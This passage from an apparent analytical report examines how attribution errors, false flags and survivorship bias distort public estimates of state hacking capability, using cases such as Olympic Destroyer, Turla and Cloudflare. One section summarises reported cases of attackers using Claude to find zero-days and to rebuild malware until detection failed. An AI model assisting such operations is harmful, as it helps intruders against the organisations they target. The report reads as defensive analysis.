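There are also signs of success against difficult targets. The NSA apparently aimed for 55–60% of GENIE's reporting to come from "hard targets", though the budget's wording is terse. Gellman and Nakashima reported that the intelligence budget ranked Iran, North Korea, China and Russia as the most challenging countries to penetrate. A country can be a hard target and still have many weakly defended computers, such as a router in a provincial office. The goal therefore shows that the agency expected regular intelligence from its main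 rivals, but not that it could get into their hardened networks.

An agency's internal log of attempted intrusions would answer the question much better. If a log recorded that the agency had tried to steal a particular file from each of 40 organizations, had got into 31, and had obtained the file from 12, its success rate would be 78% for entry and 30% for theft. If the log also recorded each organization's defenses, an analyst could compare hardened networks with ordinary ones. None of the leaks described here is known to contain such a log, so they give a much better idea of how many intrusions the public misses than of how often a well-defended organization stops one.

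## How uncertain attribution distorts estimates of state capability

A count of one state's intrusions depends on judgments about who was behind each one. A wrong judgment moves an intrusion, and whatever it seemed to show about the attacker's skill, from one state's record to another's or from a criminal's to a state's. Attribution errors therefore also affect estimates of what states can do.

### What attribution rests on

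Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treated attribution as a matter of degree that investigators work out on three levels. At the technical level, investigators establish how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they add other information to build a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, they try to determine who was responsible and why. Certainty tends to fall from the technical level to the strategic, because investigators can often read the method of entry from the affected machines but have to infer a motive.

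Most of the examples in this table come from Rid and Buchanan.

| Evidence | Where it helped | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reused code | The sabotage program Stuxnet and the spying program Duqu shared code that few people could have had | Many intruders use tools that anyone can download |
| Infrastructure, such as servers | US prosecutors cited it when they charged five Chinese officers in 2014 | Intruders can rent or hijack servers |
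| Working hours | The same officers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends in Shanghai | A timetable is easy to fake |
| Language | Kaspersky found Spanish slang in spyware called Careto | Words are easy to plant |
| Targets | Stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency, and stolen card numbers suggest criminals | Several states may want the same plans |
| Intelligence sources | US investigators used intercepts, human sources and overhead images to trace intrusions in the late 1990s to Russia | Outsiders can seldom check them |

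Governments can use all six kinds of evidence, while security firms mostly lack the sixth. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. They also found that the most convincing published evidence usually came from an operator's mistake. An attacker that makes few mistakes is therefore less likely to be named, and its intrusions are more likely to be missing from lists of state operations.

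### Clusters, countries and agencies

An attribution can name a cluster, a country or an agency. A cluster is a set of intrusions that analysts group because they share tools, servers or habits. Analysts can use a cluster's name for years without knowing who the intruders work for. Naming a country requires evidence about whose interests the intruders serve, and naming an agency usually requires evidence about particular people or buildings.

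Rid and Buchanan describe how the security firm CrowdStrike attributed a cluster of intrusions to a Chinese army unit in 2014. One of its researchers noticed that several intrusions involved someone using the name "cpyy". Registration records linked the name to a man called Chen Ping, and an online photo album labelled "office" showed buildings and military hats. The researcher matched the pictures to the unit's Shanghai headquarters. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, though they noted that two other leading firms were more sceptical of research into hackers' online identities.

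Mixing up the three levels distorts estimates of capability. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists nine public names, including Sandworm and VoodooBear, for a single unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. An analyst who counted names would credit Russia with nine capable groups instead of one. Counting only countries would group a cheap contractor like i-Soon with China's best government unit, and their average would not accurately describe either one.

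Some security firms attribute intrusions to a group without naming the country behind it. In early 2026, the American firm Palo Alto Networks published a report on a widespread campaign against governments by a group it called TGR-STA-1030, but did not name a country. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company denied that Chinese procurement rules had anything to do with the omission. Whatever the reason, anyone counting intrusions by country has to leave the campaign out or guess which country was responsible.

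### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware that erased data hit the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. The Games' website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and Wi-Fi failed. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within weeks there was published evidence against three countries:

- **China.** The security firm Intezer Labs found that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group. It also found a function that it had previously seen only in another Chinese group's software.
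- **North Korea.** The malware erased only the first part of large files, as software from the North Korean group Lazarus did. It also looked for a file whose name resembled those used in a theft from a bank in Bangladesh.
- **Russia.** It spread through networks in much the same way as NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017 that Britain blamed on the GRU that same month.

Talos, the security research team at the networking company Cisco, showed how weak much of this evidence was. The Chinese group had built its password-stealing tool from Mimikatz, a program anyone can download, so the makers of Olympic Destroyer could have done the same. Descriptions of the Lazarus software were also public, so anyone could have copied them. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* concluded that small overlaps with many unrelated groups did not identify the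 malware's author.

The strongest evidence that North Korea made Olympic Destroyer was forged. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, that lists the tools used to build it. Kaspersky's researchers reported in Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* that the malware's header exactly matched known Lazarus software and no other file they had. But some of them doubted the match because North Korea had little motive, as its leader's sister was at the Olympic opening ceremony.

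Kaspersky's researchers compared the malware's header with the program itself. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s, but the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Someone must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The researchers found a later version of the malware, apparently finished within two hours of the attack, with a genuine header. They wrote on Securelist that the attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to fake it.

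This case shows why several clues that agree can be weaker evidence than they look. Suppose each clue has a 30% chance of misleading an analyst. If three clues are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.3³, or about 3%. If one person planted all three, that chance is instead the chance that someone wanted to frame Lazarus. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016), a paper by Kaspersky researchers, had already collected examples of attackers planting misleading clues.

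Governments publicly attributed the Olympic Destroyer attack in October 2020, 32 months after it happened. Britain said that the GRU's Unit 74455 had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers and was at least 95% likely to be responsible. The United States charged six of the unit's officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) alleges that two of them wrote parts of the malware, but no trial has tested the accusations. *The Washington Post* had reported within weeks of the attack that unnamed US officials blamed Russian military spies, so the planted clues may have confused the public for much longer than they confused governments.

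Anyone who accepted the Lazarus fingerprint in 2018 would have raised their estimate of North Korea's capability, though North Korea had no part in the attack, and missed evidence of Russia's. The later attribution to Russia added a disruptive attack to its record and showed that it could imitate another state's software in a detail few analysts checked, which the damage alone would not have revealed. The forgery also makes older attributions a little less certain if they relied mainly on matching fingerprints of the same kind.

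### Turla and the Iranian tools

The Russian group Turla misled investigators with genuine evidence. In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published advisories about Turla's use of two implants, Neuron and Nautilus. The implants had turned up on machines alongside Snake, a toolkit Turla was known to use, so a reader would naturally have assumed that Turla had made all three.

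The NCSC's *Advisory* (2019) corrected that impression in October 2019, and the NSA (2019) published its own version the same day. After looking at more victims, many of them in the Middle East, the agencies concluded that Neuron and Nautilus were "very likely Iranian in origin". Some victims had the implants but not Snake. On some machines, the implant was first installed from an internet address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers connected to it later. Turla could not have done that without the Iranians' cryptographic keys.

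Turla had broken into the Iranian hackers' own systems. It copied their files, records of their keystrokes, lists of their current victims and the code needed to build Neuron. It also used their control servers to send its own software to victims. The agencies concluded that the Iranians almost certainly did not know. One reason to believe this is that Turla had to search for some of the Iranian back doors, in at least 35 countries, when a partner could have asked for a list. One recovered log listed more than 3,500 internet addresses that Turla had checked.

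The correction attributed to Iran two tools that had appeared to be Russian. But it also showed that Turla could steal another intelligence service's access, which is arguably harder than writing an implant. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* described this as apparently the first publicly known case of its kind. Iran was credited with more tools and more victims, but it also gained a reputation for protecting its own operations badly.

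When Turla entered an organization through an Iranian back door, Iran had already beaten that organization's defences, so Turla's entry did not test them independently. Counting the two intrusions as separate successes would overstate how often defences fail against an attacker who starts without access.

### How one wrong link spreads

Analysts recognize new cases by comparing them with old ones, so a mistake about one tool affects every case they tie to it. Suppose investigators find Neuron at 40 organizations. Only Turla was present at ten of them, only Iranian hackers at 24, and both at six. An analyst who believes the tool belongs to Turla credits Russia with 40 intrusions and Iran with none, when the correct figures are 16 for Russia and 30 for Iran. The analyst has overstated Russia's activity with this tool by a factor of two and a half and missed Iran's entirely.

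The error can spread beyond the cases that share the tool. If an analyst wrongly attributes an intrusion to Turla, they may treat the other software and servers found there as signs of Turla and use them to attribute the next case. If each link in this chain is 90% likely to be right, the chance that four links are all right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An analyst who reports the last attribution with the same confidence as the first therefore overstates it considerably.

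Nearly two years passed between the NCSC's first advisory and its correction. Any work based on the earlier version also needs correcting. Datasets such as DCID rely on public attributions, so somebody has to change each affected entry.

### When sophistication counts as proof of a state

Analysts sometimes conclude that a state was behind an intrusion because it looks too sophisticated for anyone else. This reasoning can be sound when the operation required scarce resources. Rid and Buchanan point out that Stuxnet's makers needed hard-to-get details of an Iranian enrichment plant and centrifuges of the same model for testing. No private group, and few governments, could have managed that. In most cases, though, the only evidence of sophistication is well-written malware or a zero-day, which some criminals can also buy or make.

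If analysts attribute sophisticated intrusions to states and then use those attributions to estimate how sophisticated states are, their reasoning is circular. Suppose a state carries out 100 intrusions, 20 with advanced methods and 80 with ordinary ones, while criminals carry out 900, 10 of them advanced. Analysts who attribute by skill alone will credit the state with all 30 advanced intrusions and no others. If other evidence also lets them identify 20 of the state's ordinary intrusions, they will credit it with 50 intrusions, 60% of them advanced, although the true share is 20%.

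When a state's ordinary intrusions are mistaken for crime, the public record exaggerates the state's typical skill and understates how many intrusions it carries out. The Defense Science Board expected the strongest states to use the simplest method that works, so a simple method doesn't show that an intrusion was criminal.

If a criminal or an insider gets into a hardened network, an analyst may mistakenly decide that only a state could have done it. The case is then counted as evidence that states can get into hardened networks, which can support the claim that nobody can keep out a top-tier state.

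Considering motive alongside the technical evidence does not necessarily make attribution more reliable. According to *Honing Cyber Attribution*, linking a group to a country by asking who benefits can produce false positives, because so many parties have a motive. Rid and Buchanan describe a hypothetical case in which Saudi investigators trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

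### What AI has done to this kind of evidence

Skill was a better sign of a state when it was harder to acquire. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers the company caught using its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In November 2025 Anthropic had described a suspected state campaign in which AI carried out much of the attack by itself. By September 2026 it had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

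Three of Anthropic's cases show the problem:

- A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, this person developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.
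- A group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations, including foreign government agencies. One of their automated systems produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- A Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic linked to a known Russian espionage group, targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the operator's malware, and rebuilt it until they could not.

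Someone who saw only the malware might well attribute all three to intelligence services. The second case is hard to classify even with far more information. The group collected material that matched a state's intelligence interests, and one student was interviewing for an offensive hacking job, but the operators did their hands-on work against victims inside China. Anthropic called it an espionage operation but did not name an agency.

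A hypothetical example illustrates how much the evidence has weakened. Suppose states carry out 200 of 1,000 intrusions and others carry out the remaining 800, and AI makes advanced methods somewhat more common among states and ten times as common among everyone else.

| | Advanced intrusions by states | Advanced intrusions by others | States' share of advanced intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 86% |
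| After | 120 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 43% |

Before the change, an analyst who attributes every advanced intrusion to a state is right 86% of the time. Afterwards, the analyst is wrong more than half the time, and would report that state intrusions had risen from 116 to 280 although the actual number stayed at 200.

AI may also weaken other clues. If software rebuilds itself whenever a security product detects it, later versions may share less code with earlier ones. The French-speaking activist ran Claude with stolen API keys, the credentials other customers' programs used to reach the service, so the activity blended in with theirs.

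Anthropic sees only people who use its models and chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones, so we can't tell from its findings what share of advanced intrusions now comes from individuals. Other evidence can still support attribution, as when the company linked the Russian-speaking operator to Russia through targets, methods and published research. But a sophisticated intrusion discovered in 2026 is much weaker evidence of state involvement than the same intrusion would have been in 2015.

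### Whose operations get named

Attribution also depends on who is publishing. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media* (Maschmeyer and Smeets) examined which of the operations described by commercial security firms got the most news coverage. Operations that used zero-days got significantly more coverage, but those attributed to Russia, China, Iran or North Korea did not. If that is right, journalists add little to the emphasis on those four countries, and most of it comes from the firms' earlier choices about what to publish.

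Most of these firms are Western and seldom describe Western operations, though Kaspersky does. GCHQ also declined to comment on Western operations when the Turla advisory came out, according to Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019).

China often accuses the United States of hacking, but outsiders can check little of the evidence. Dark Reading's *China's Dogged Campaign to Portray Itself as Victim of US Hacking* describes research by the security firm SentinelOne on these accusations. Chinese state media blamed the United States for an attack on an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan and quoted a report by the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 that outsiders could not find. A Chinese industry alliance published a long review of American hacking, but fewer than a third of its roughly 150 citations were to Chinese firms. Many of the accusations that cited evidence relied on leaked American documents.

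The Chinese accusations may still be true. Cary, a SentinelOne researcher, thought that Chinese firms probably had some relevant data, though it was unclear whether the data would prove their claims. But accusations that repeat old leaks add no information about American capability. Public estimates of that capability therefore still depend heavily on documents from around 2013, while Western firms publish new evidence about China every year.

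Western governments do not always publish evidence for their attributions. Rid and Buchanan describe a 2012 speech in which the US defence secretary discussed a destructive attack on Saudi Arabia's state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, Iran's online activities. Newspapers took this as an accusation, but the speech contained no evidence linking the two. Britain's statement on Olympic Destroyer gave a probability but no technical evidence. Governments have a reason to sound certain. Edwards (2017) argued that overstating their ability to attack and to identify attackers may deter others.

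### Does attribution get easier as the stakes rise?

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who co-wrote *A tale of two cybers*, has argued that attribution is more reliable for serious attacks than for minor ones. An attack on a valuable target is usually complex, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. If he is right, the errors described here would mostly affect minor cases, and the record of major operations would be fairly accurate.

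Rid and Buchanan found that the damage an incident causes largely determines how much effort goes into investigating it, and that a single mistake may be enough to identify an intruder. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, by Egloff, says that states have become better at attribution and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Olympic Destroyer is consistent with these findings. It was a very public attack that several firms and governments investigated, and the work eventually led to the unit being identified and individual officers being charged.

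But Rid and Buchanan also found that sophisticated attackers take longer to identify and are harder to identify at all. The attacker's sophistication and the investigators' extra effort therefore have opposite effects. Suppose an ordinary operation leaves 20 clues, any one of which would identify the attacker, and investigators have a 10% chance of finding each. They will identify the attacker about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Now suppose a top-priority operation leaves only two clues, but investigators work much harder. If they have a 90% chance of finding each clue, they succeed 99% of the time, and attribution has become easier, as Lindsay argues. If they have a 50% chance, they succeed 75% of the time, and attribution has become harder even though they are five times as likely to find each clue.

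Lindsay's argument also depends on the victim knowing what is at stake. Sabotage causes visible damage, but spies try to cause none. Rid and Buchanan note that when a victim sees no damage, the investigation may end before it properly starts. Careto, spyware containing Spanish slang, had been active since at least 2007 when Kaspersky exposed it in 2014 and called it the most advanced campaign in the world. Maschmeyer and Smeets found that it made few headlines, whereas Olympic Destroyer produced more than 2,000 news stories. Kaspersky named no country, and Careto's operators dismantled it within an hour of the firm's report.

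Egloff's observation has the same limit, because it concerns activity that someone has discovered and recognized as significant. If a state copied a company's most valuable file and nobody noticed, the high stakes could not lead to a better investigation, because nobody would investigate. Lindsay's argument is therefore much stronger for attacks like Olympic Destroyer than for quiet theft from one well-defended organization.

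## Why successful defence leaves little evidence

A breach leaves evidence that people can show others, such as stolen files, altered software or an account that nobody in the company created. A repelled operation may leave only one blocked email among the thousands a filter discards that day. Kaspersky's software blocked an Equation Group attack in 2013 and gave it only a generic label.

Defenders who know they stopped an attack may keep quiet to avoid telling the intruder which method failed, and disclosure laws rarely require a company to report an attack that caused no harm. Journalists have little interest in attacks that failed. Even security firms hold back, and Cyber Daily quoted one, SentinelOne, as calling talk of being targeted "practically taboo" in its trade. The public would therefore hear of few successful defences whether states failed in 5% of their attempts or in 95%.

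### What Wald could count

People often explain this kind of gap with a story about American bombers in the Second World War. In the story, officers want to put armour where returning planes have the most bullet holes, but the statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this scene. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of wartime memoranda, sets out the mathematics but gives the military no advice. However, Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how to allow for the missing planes. Analysts later used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

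In an example that Casselman works through, 400 planes leave and 380 return:

| Hits on the returning plane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planes | 320 | 32 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The returning planes had taken 102 hits between them, and none of those hits had brought a plane down. Someone who saw only these planes might think that hits were harmless. Wald also knew that 20 planes were missing. He assumed that enemy fire had downed all of them, and in the simplest version of the calculation that every hit was equally dangerous. If *q* is the chance of surviving one hit, then

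32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The 80 on the right is the number of planes the enemy hit, which is the 400 that left minus the 320 that came back untouched. Each term on the left is the number of planes that would have taken a given number of hits if hits never downed a plane. The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of downing the plane.

This works only because Wald knew how many planes had left. If 580 had left instead of 400, the same 380 returning planes would imply that each hit downed a plane about 49% of the time. The equivalent figure for state breaches is the number of intrusions an intelligence agency has attempted, which nobody outside the agency knows. Losses are also harder to see than in Wald's case, because a breached ministry can keep working as usual, while a plane that doesn't return is plainly missing.

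The public record of intrusions has the opposite bias to Wald's data. Wald saw the planes that returned and had to infer what happened to the rest, whereas the record consists mostly of defences that failed. It doesn't show how many attacks were stopped or how many other intrusions never became public. Wald could also assume that hits fell evenly over a plane, but intruders look for the weakest part of a defence.

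### Four histories that look the same

An organization with no publicly known breach has one of four histories:

| History | What the organization itself knows | What could make it public |
|---|---|---|
| Never targeted | Nothing | Nothing to reveal |
| Targeted and held | Perhaps a blocked email or some odd traffic | The organization's own announcement, or the attacker's files |
| Breached unnoticed | Nothing | A later discovery, a leak, a warning from outside |
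| Breached and silent | Everything its investigators found | A regulator, an insider, a journalist |

The organization can rule out the last of these in its own case, but outsiders can't rule out any of them. The organization also can't easily tell the other three apart, since its logs may be empty whether a spy succeeded or was never there.

After *Der Spiegel* published another batch of NSA documents in January 2015, the essay *If the NSA has been hacking everything* asked how it was "that nobody ever spotted them". The obvious answers were that security products did not work or that their makers were looking away. Before the leaks, most of the agency's victims would have had clean records, so a survey of them would have found little sign of a problem.

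### What a clean record proves

How much a clean record proves depends on *d*, the chance that an intrusion becomes publicly known. Take 1,000 organizations, of which 10% can keep a state out, and assume that the state has tried to get into all of them. The 100 strong ones have clean records. The state has breached the other 900, and if *d* is 0.5, half of those breaches are public. That leaves 450 breached organizations with clean records alongside the 100 strong ones, so an organization with a clean record has a 100 in 550 chance of being strong, or about 18%. In general, if *s* is the share of strong organizations,

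P(strong | clean record) = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*))

| *d* | Breached organizations with clean records | Chance that a clean record belongs to a strong organization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 18% |
| 0.09 | 819 | 11% |
| 0.006 | 895 | 10% |

The last two rows use the invented values of *d* from the start of the report for ordinary and top-priority state operations. With the top-priority value, a clean record is almost no evidence of strong defence, because nearly every organization would have one whether or not it was strong.

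Two of the assumptions strongly affect this result. If the state has tried only a fifth of the organizations, it has breached 180 of the weak ones. With *d* at 0.5, 90 of those breaches are public, and the chance that a clean record belongs to a strong organization falls from 18% to 11%. By contrast, if the state got into each weak organization ten times and each breach had a 9% chance of becoming public, only 39% of the weak ones would still have clean records (0.91¹⁰), and the chance would rise to 22%. That figure is probably too high, because whatever hid one breach, such as missing logs, would tend to hide the others too.

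An organization can learn more from its own history than outsiders can, because it knows about the breaches it has kept quiet. It can replace *d* in the formula with the higher chance that it would have found a breach itself. A year with no detected breach is therefore stronger evidence of successful defence at a company that checks its logs carefully than at one that deletes them after a month, even though their public records look the same.

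### Thirty attempts repelled

A count of failed attempts would be better evidence than a clean record, but even that proves less than people tend to think. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that if none of *n* patients has had a complication, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The limit is the rate *p* that would produce no events in *n* cases only 5% of the time. It solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n* for large *n*.

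An organization that has repelled 30 attempts can rule out a success rate much above 10%, but not 10% itself, because at that rate 30 attempts in a row would fail about 4% of the time. A state with a 10% success rate would have a 65% chance of getting in at least once in its next ten attempts. To rule out a success rate much above 1%, the organization would need to repel 300 attempts in a row.

The attempts also have to be verified and independent. Thirty emails from one campaign to 30 employees are closer to one attempt than to 30, since a filter that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Verification is harder because a company may miss some attempts, including successful ones. Suppose a state makes 60 attempts on a company and 20 succeed. If the company notices 30 of the failures and none of the successes, its log will show 30 attempts, all of them stopped, although the state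 got in a third of the time.

The attempts must also resemble those the organization is worried about. Thirty failed phishing campaigns do not give an upper bound on the success rate of an operation that uses bribed staff and tampered hardware. RAND expects leading states to run only a handful of OC5 operations each, so no single organization will face 30 of them.

With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has yet been observed. After 30 failed attempts, two common ones give average estimates of about 3% and 1.6%. An analyst who began with evidence worth four successes in ten earlier attempts would estimate 10%, or four in 40. The paper recommends being "candid" and using whatever information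 exists, rather than treating a cautious upper limit as the estimate.

### Successes that became public

A few organizations have described attacks that they stopped or contained. Each had a reason to do so, and the attacks were mostly modest.

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes phishing emails that a suspected China-based group sent to some of the company's employees. The senders posed as ChatGPT users with a problem and attached a file that would have given them control of the computer. OpenAI learned of the campaign only when an outside source tipped it off in May 2024. Its staff then contacted the employees and found that the company's filters had kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. Without the tip, the only record of this success would probably have been a filter's log. The group had also written to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not normally protect.

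Proofpoint, a security firm that had seen the same campaign, reported that it targeted fewer than ten people and used no technically sophisticated malware, and could not tie it to a specific state objective with high confidence. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported the attempt that month but did not name the target. Readers could not have credited OpenAI with a successful defence until October, when OpenAI described the group in a report on people who misused its models. The case shows that OpenAI could stop a simple attack by a group that may work for a state, but not that it could stop a top-tier state.

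SentinelOne's case is easy to overstate. Security firms don't usually describe attacks on themselves, but SentinelOne did so in *Top Tier Target* in April 2025 and added details in *Follow the Smoke* that June. In October 2024, intruders whom the firm linked to China had probed some of its internet-facing servers. SentinelOne found no sign of compromise and had high confidence that they had only mapped the servers and checked which were available, probably to prepare for something later. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Espionage Crews Circle SentinelOne in Year-Long Reconnaissance Campaign* described this and other probes as twelve months of "deflecting", but mapping a server falls short of trying to break in. SentinelOne's careful monitoring may have deterred the intruders, or they may have intended to come back. The firm wrote that it published to promote openness and cooperation, but it also sells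 protection against such intruders.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, gave the most complete account. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes how an intruder, probably working for a state, got in with an access token and the credentials for three service accounts, all stolen from Okta, a company that manages logins. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after the theft at Okta but missed these four because it wrongly believed nobody used them.

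- On 14 November 2023 the intruder began probing, and the next day reached the company's internal wiki and bug database.
- The intruder opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, mostly about remote access, passwords and the running of the global network.
- On 22 November the intruder gained a lasting foothold on one server, and over the next day viewed 120 stores of source code and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare assumed that the intruder had taken all 76.
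- An attempt to reach a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use failed, as did attempts on many other systems.
- On 23 November the intruder added an account to an administrators' group, which set off an alarm two minutes later. Cloudflare shut down that account 35 minutes after the alarm, and the last trace of the intruder dates from the next morning.

Cloudflare concluded that the intruder wanted lasting access to its global network and did not get it. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. This is much stronger evidence of successful defence than a blocked email, because the intruder was already inside, was looking for a way to the network, and left a trail that two sets of investigators followed. The trail covers only nine days before the alarm, though, and an operation with years available might have waited for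 a better opening. Cloudflare also sells the kind of access controls that it credited with stopping the intruder.

An analyst would correctly record the Cloudflare case as a breach, because the intruder probably took source code. But Cloudflare also successfully defended the asset that the intruder seems to have wanted most. A database with only a "breached" column would omit the successful defence, and other entries in the public record may omit partial successes in the same way.

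The NSA described one success in slides that were not meant for the public. NSA's *TUTELAGE* (2015) is a presentation from the Snowden files about a system that guarded the US Defense Department's connections to the internet. Parsons's *NSA Summaries* dates it to after 11 February 2011. The agency spied on foreign hackers to learn what they were preparing, then built countermeasures before they attacked. In 2009 it prepared one against a method used in BYZANTINE HADES, its name for a set of Chinese intrusions. On 21 and 22 October 2010 the hackers used that method to send a malicious document to four people, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the countermeasure stopped it.

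Few organizations could copy this defence, because it depended on reading the attacker's plans a year in advance. The 794 "operational effects" that the slides report against 28 categories of threat are measures in place, not attacks stopped, and some target common criminal software. One of the system's tools let an attack appear to succeed when it had never reached its target. An attacker misled this way could record the failure as a success, so even the attacker's own logs, if leaked, might overstate how often it got in.

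A second NSA presentation, which Der Spiegel (2015) published on the same day, attributes to BYZANTINE HADES at least 30,000 incidents and 500 significant intrusions in Defense Department systems, and at least 1,600 penetrated computers. That is about one significant intrusion for every 60 incidents. This ratio can't be treated as the state's success rate, because an "incident" need not be a separate attempt and the department could count only what it had noticed. Still, a reader who saw only the story of the protected chairman would have badly misjudged how well the department was doing.

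### Rob Joyce on what makes a target hard

Attackers see their own failures and occasionally describe them in public. In January 2016 Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, told a security conference in San Francisco how defenders could make his job harder. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) quotes him as saying that "well-run networks really do make our job hard". Joyce explained that his teams rarely broke in at the place they needed to reach. He said nothing frustrated them more than being inside a network, knowing where to find what they wanted, and having no path to it.

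That describes an intrusion without a breach, much like the later part of the Cloudflare case, and it comes from someone with no obvious reason to invent it. The measures Joyce recommended were mostly ordinary: limiting each person's access, dividing the network into separate parts, installing updates quickly, and removing passwords that programmers have left in their code. SecurityWeek reported that he said a nightmare for his teams was a network where separate devices copied all the traffic for inspection and administrators actually read the results.

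Joyce was much less encouraging about keeping intruders out. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), he said that his teams would "poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in", and that on large corporate networks persistence usually made zero-days unnecessary. When the NSA retested a network two years later, it often found the same flaws it had first reported. He also advised his audience to assume that someone had already penetrated their networks. His account therefore supports the entry version of the claim about top-tier states but casts some doubt on the chosen-asset version. He gave no figures for how often a well-run network stopped his teams altogether, and by "hard" he may only have meant slower.

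He also left out his unit's technique of slipping false data into ordinary internet traffic, as Hackett (2016) noted in *NSA Top Hacker*. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, thought the most important question was why the NSA had put him on stage at all. The agency also protects American networks, which is reason enough to give good advice. But it might equally have wanted to draw attention away from its less ordinary methods, so we can learn little from his silence about whether basic security practices would stop them.

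### When the attacker goes elsewhere

A state that can't get into one organization may get what it wants from another. Because of this displacement, the only visible sign of a strong defence may be a breach somewhere else. Joyce told his audience to look closely at their cloud providers and at connected equipment such as heating controls, because an attacker certainly would. The Cloudflare intruder's credentials came from Okta. SentinelOne found that in early 2025 someone had broken into the company that handled its employees' laptops, one of more than 70 victims of a wider campaign. SentinelOne could not tell whether the intruders were interested in the laptop company itself or in reaching its customers, so displacement is possible there but unproven.

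Displacement can make the public record both overstate and understate how well defences work. Suppose a state fails to get into ten well-defended companies, then breaks into a repair firm that all ten use and through it steals what it wanted from three of them. The public may learn only of the breach at the repair firm. All ten companies then appear not to have been breached, although three have lost their secrets. People also cite the repair firm's case as evidence that states can get in anywhere, although the state went there only because it could not get into the companies directly.

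The attacker may also move on before trying anything. If an attacker maps a company's servers, sees that someone is watching and chooses an easier target, the defence has worked, but there is no attempt to count. This has probably happened to some organizations that seem never to have been targeted. Their defences work partly because other organizations' defences are worse, and an organization that holds the only copy of something a state badly wants can't rely on that.

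## Red-team tests as evidence that does not depend on disclosure

When a red team attacks an organization with its permission, someone chooses the target before anyone knows whether the defence will hold, and the testers record the result either way. Tests therefore show the failed attempts and the total number of attempts, which the public record of intrusions lacks. Suppose testers attack 40 networks and get into 25. Whoever paid for the tests knows the success rate was 63%. If a foreign state had made the same 40 attempts with the same results and *d* were 9%, the public would have heard of about two of the 25 successes and probably none of the 15 failures.

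The public mostly gets a summary of a red-team test, because the network's owner usually owns the results and governments classify the results for their hardened networks. But the person who wrote the summary saw the failed attacks as well as the successful ones, which nobody compiling a list of breaches can do.

### The Pentagon's annual tests

Congress directed the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to assess how well military commands carry out their missions under cyber attack. DOT&E has run a programme for this since fiscal year 2003. Red teams imitate a foreign state, mostly during large exercises. The owners of the tested networks receive classified results, and DOT&E publishes a short account each year.

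DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the year's total at more than 70 events, but many of these were not attacks on a defended network. The table groups the events from that report, DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2023. The grouping is approximate because DOT&E changed its categories over the three years.

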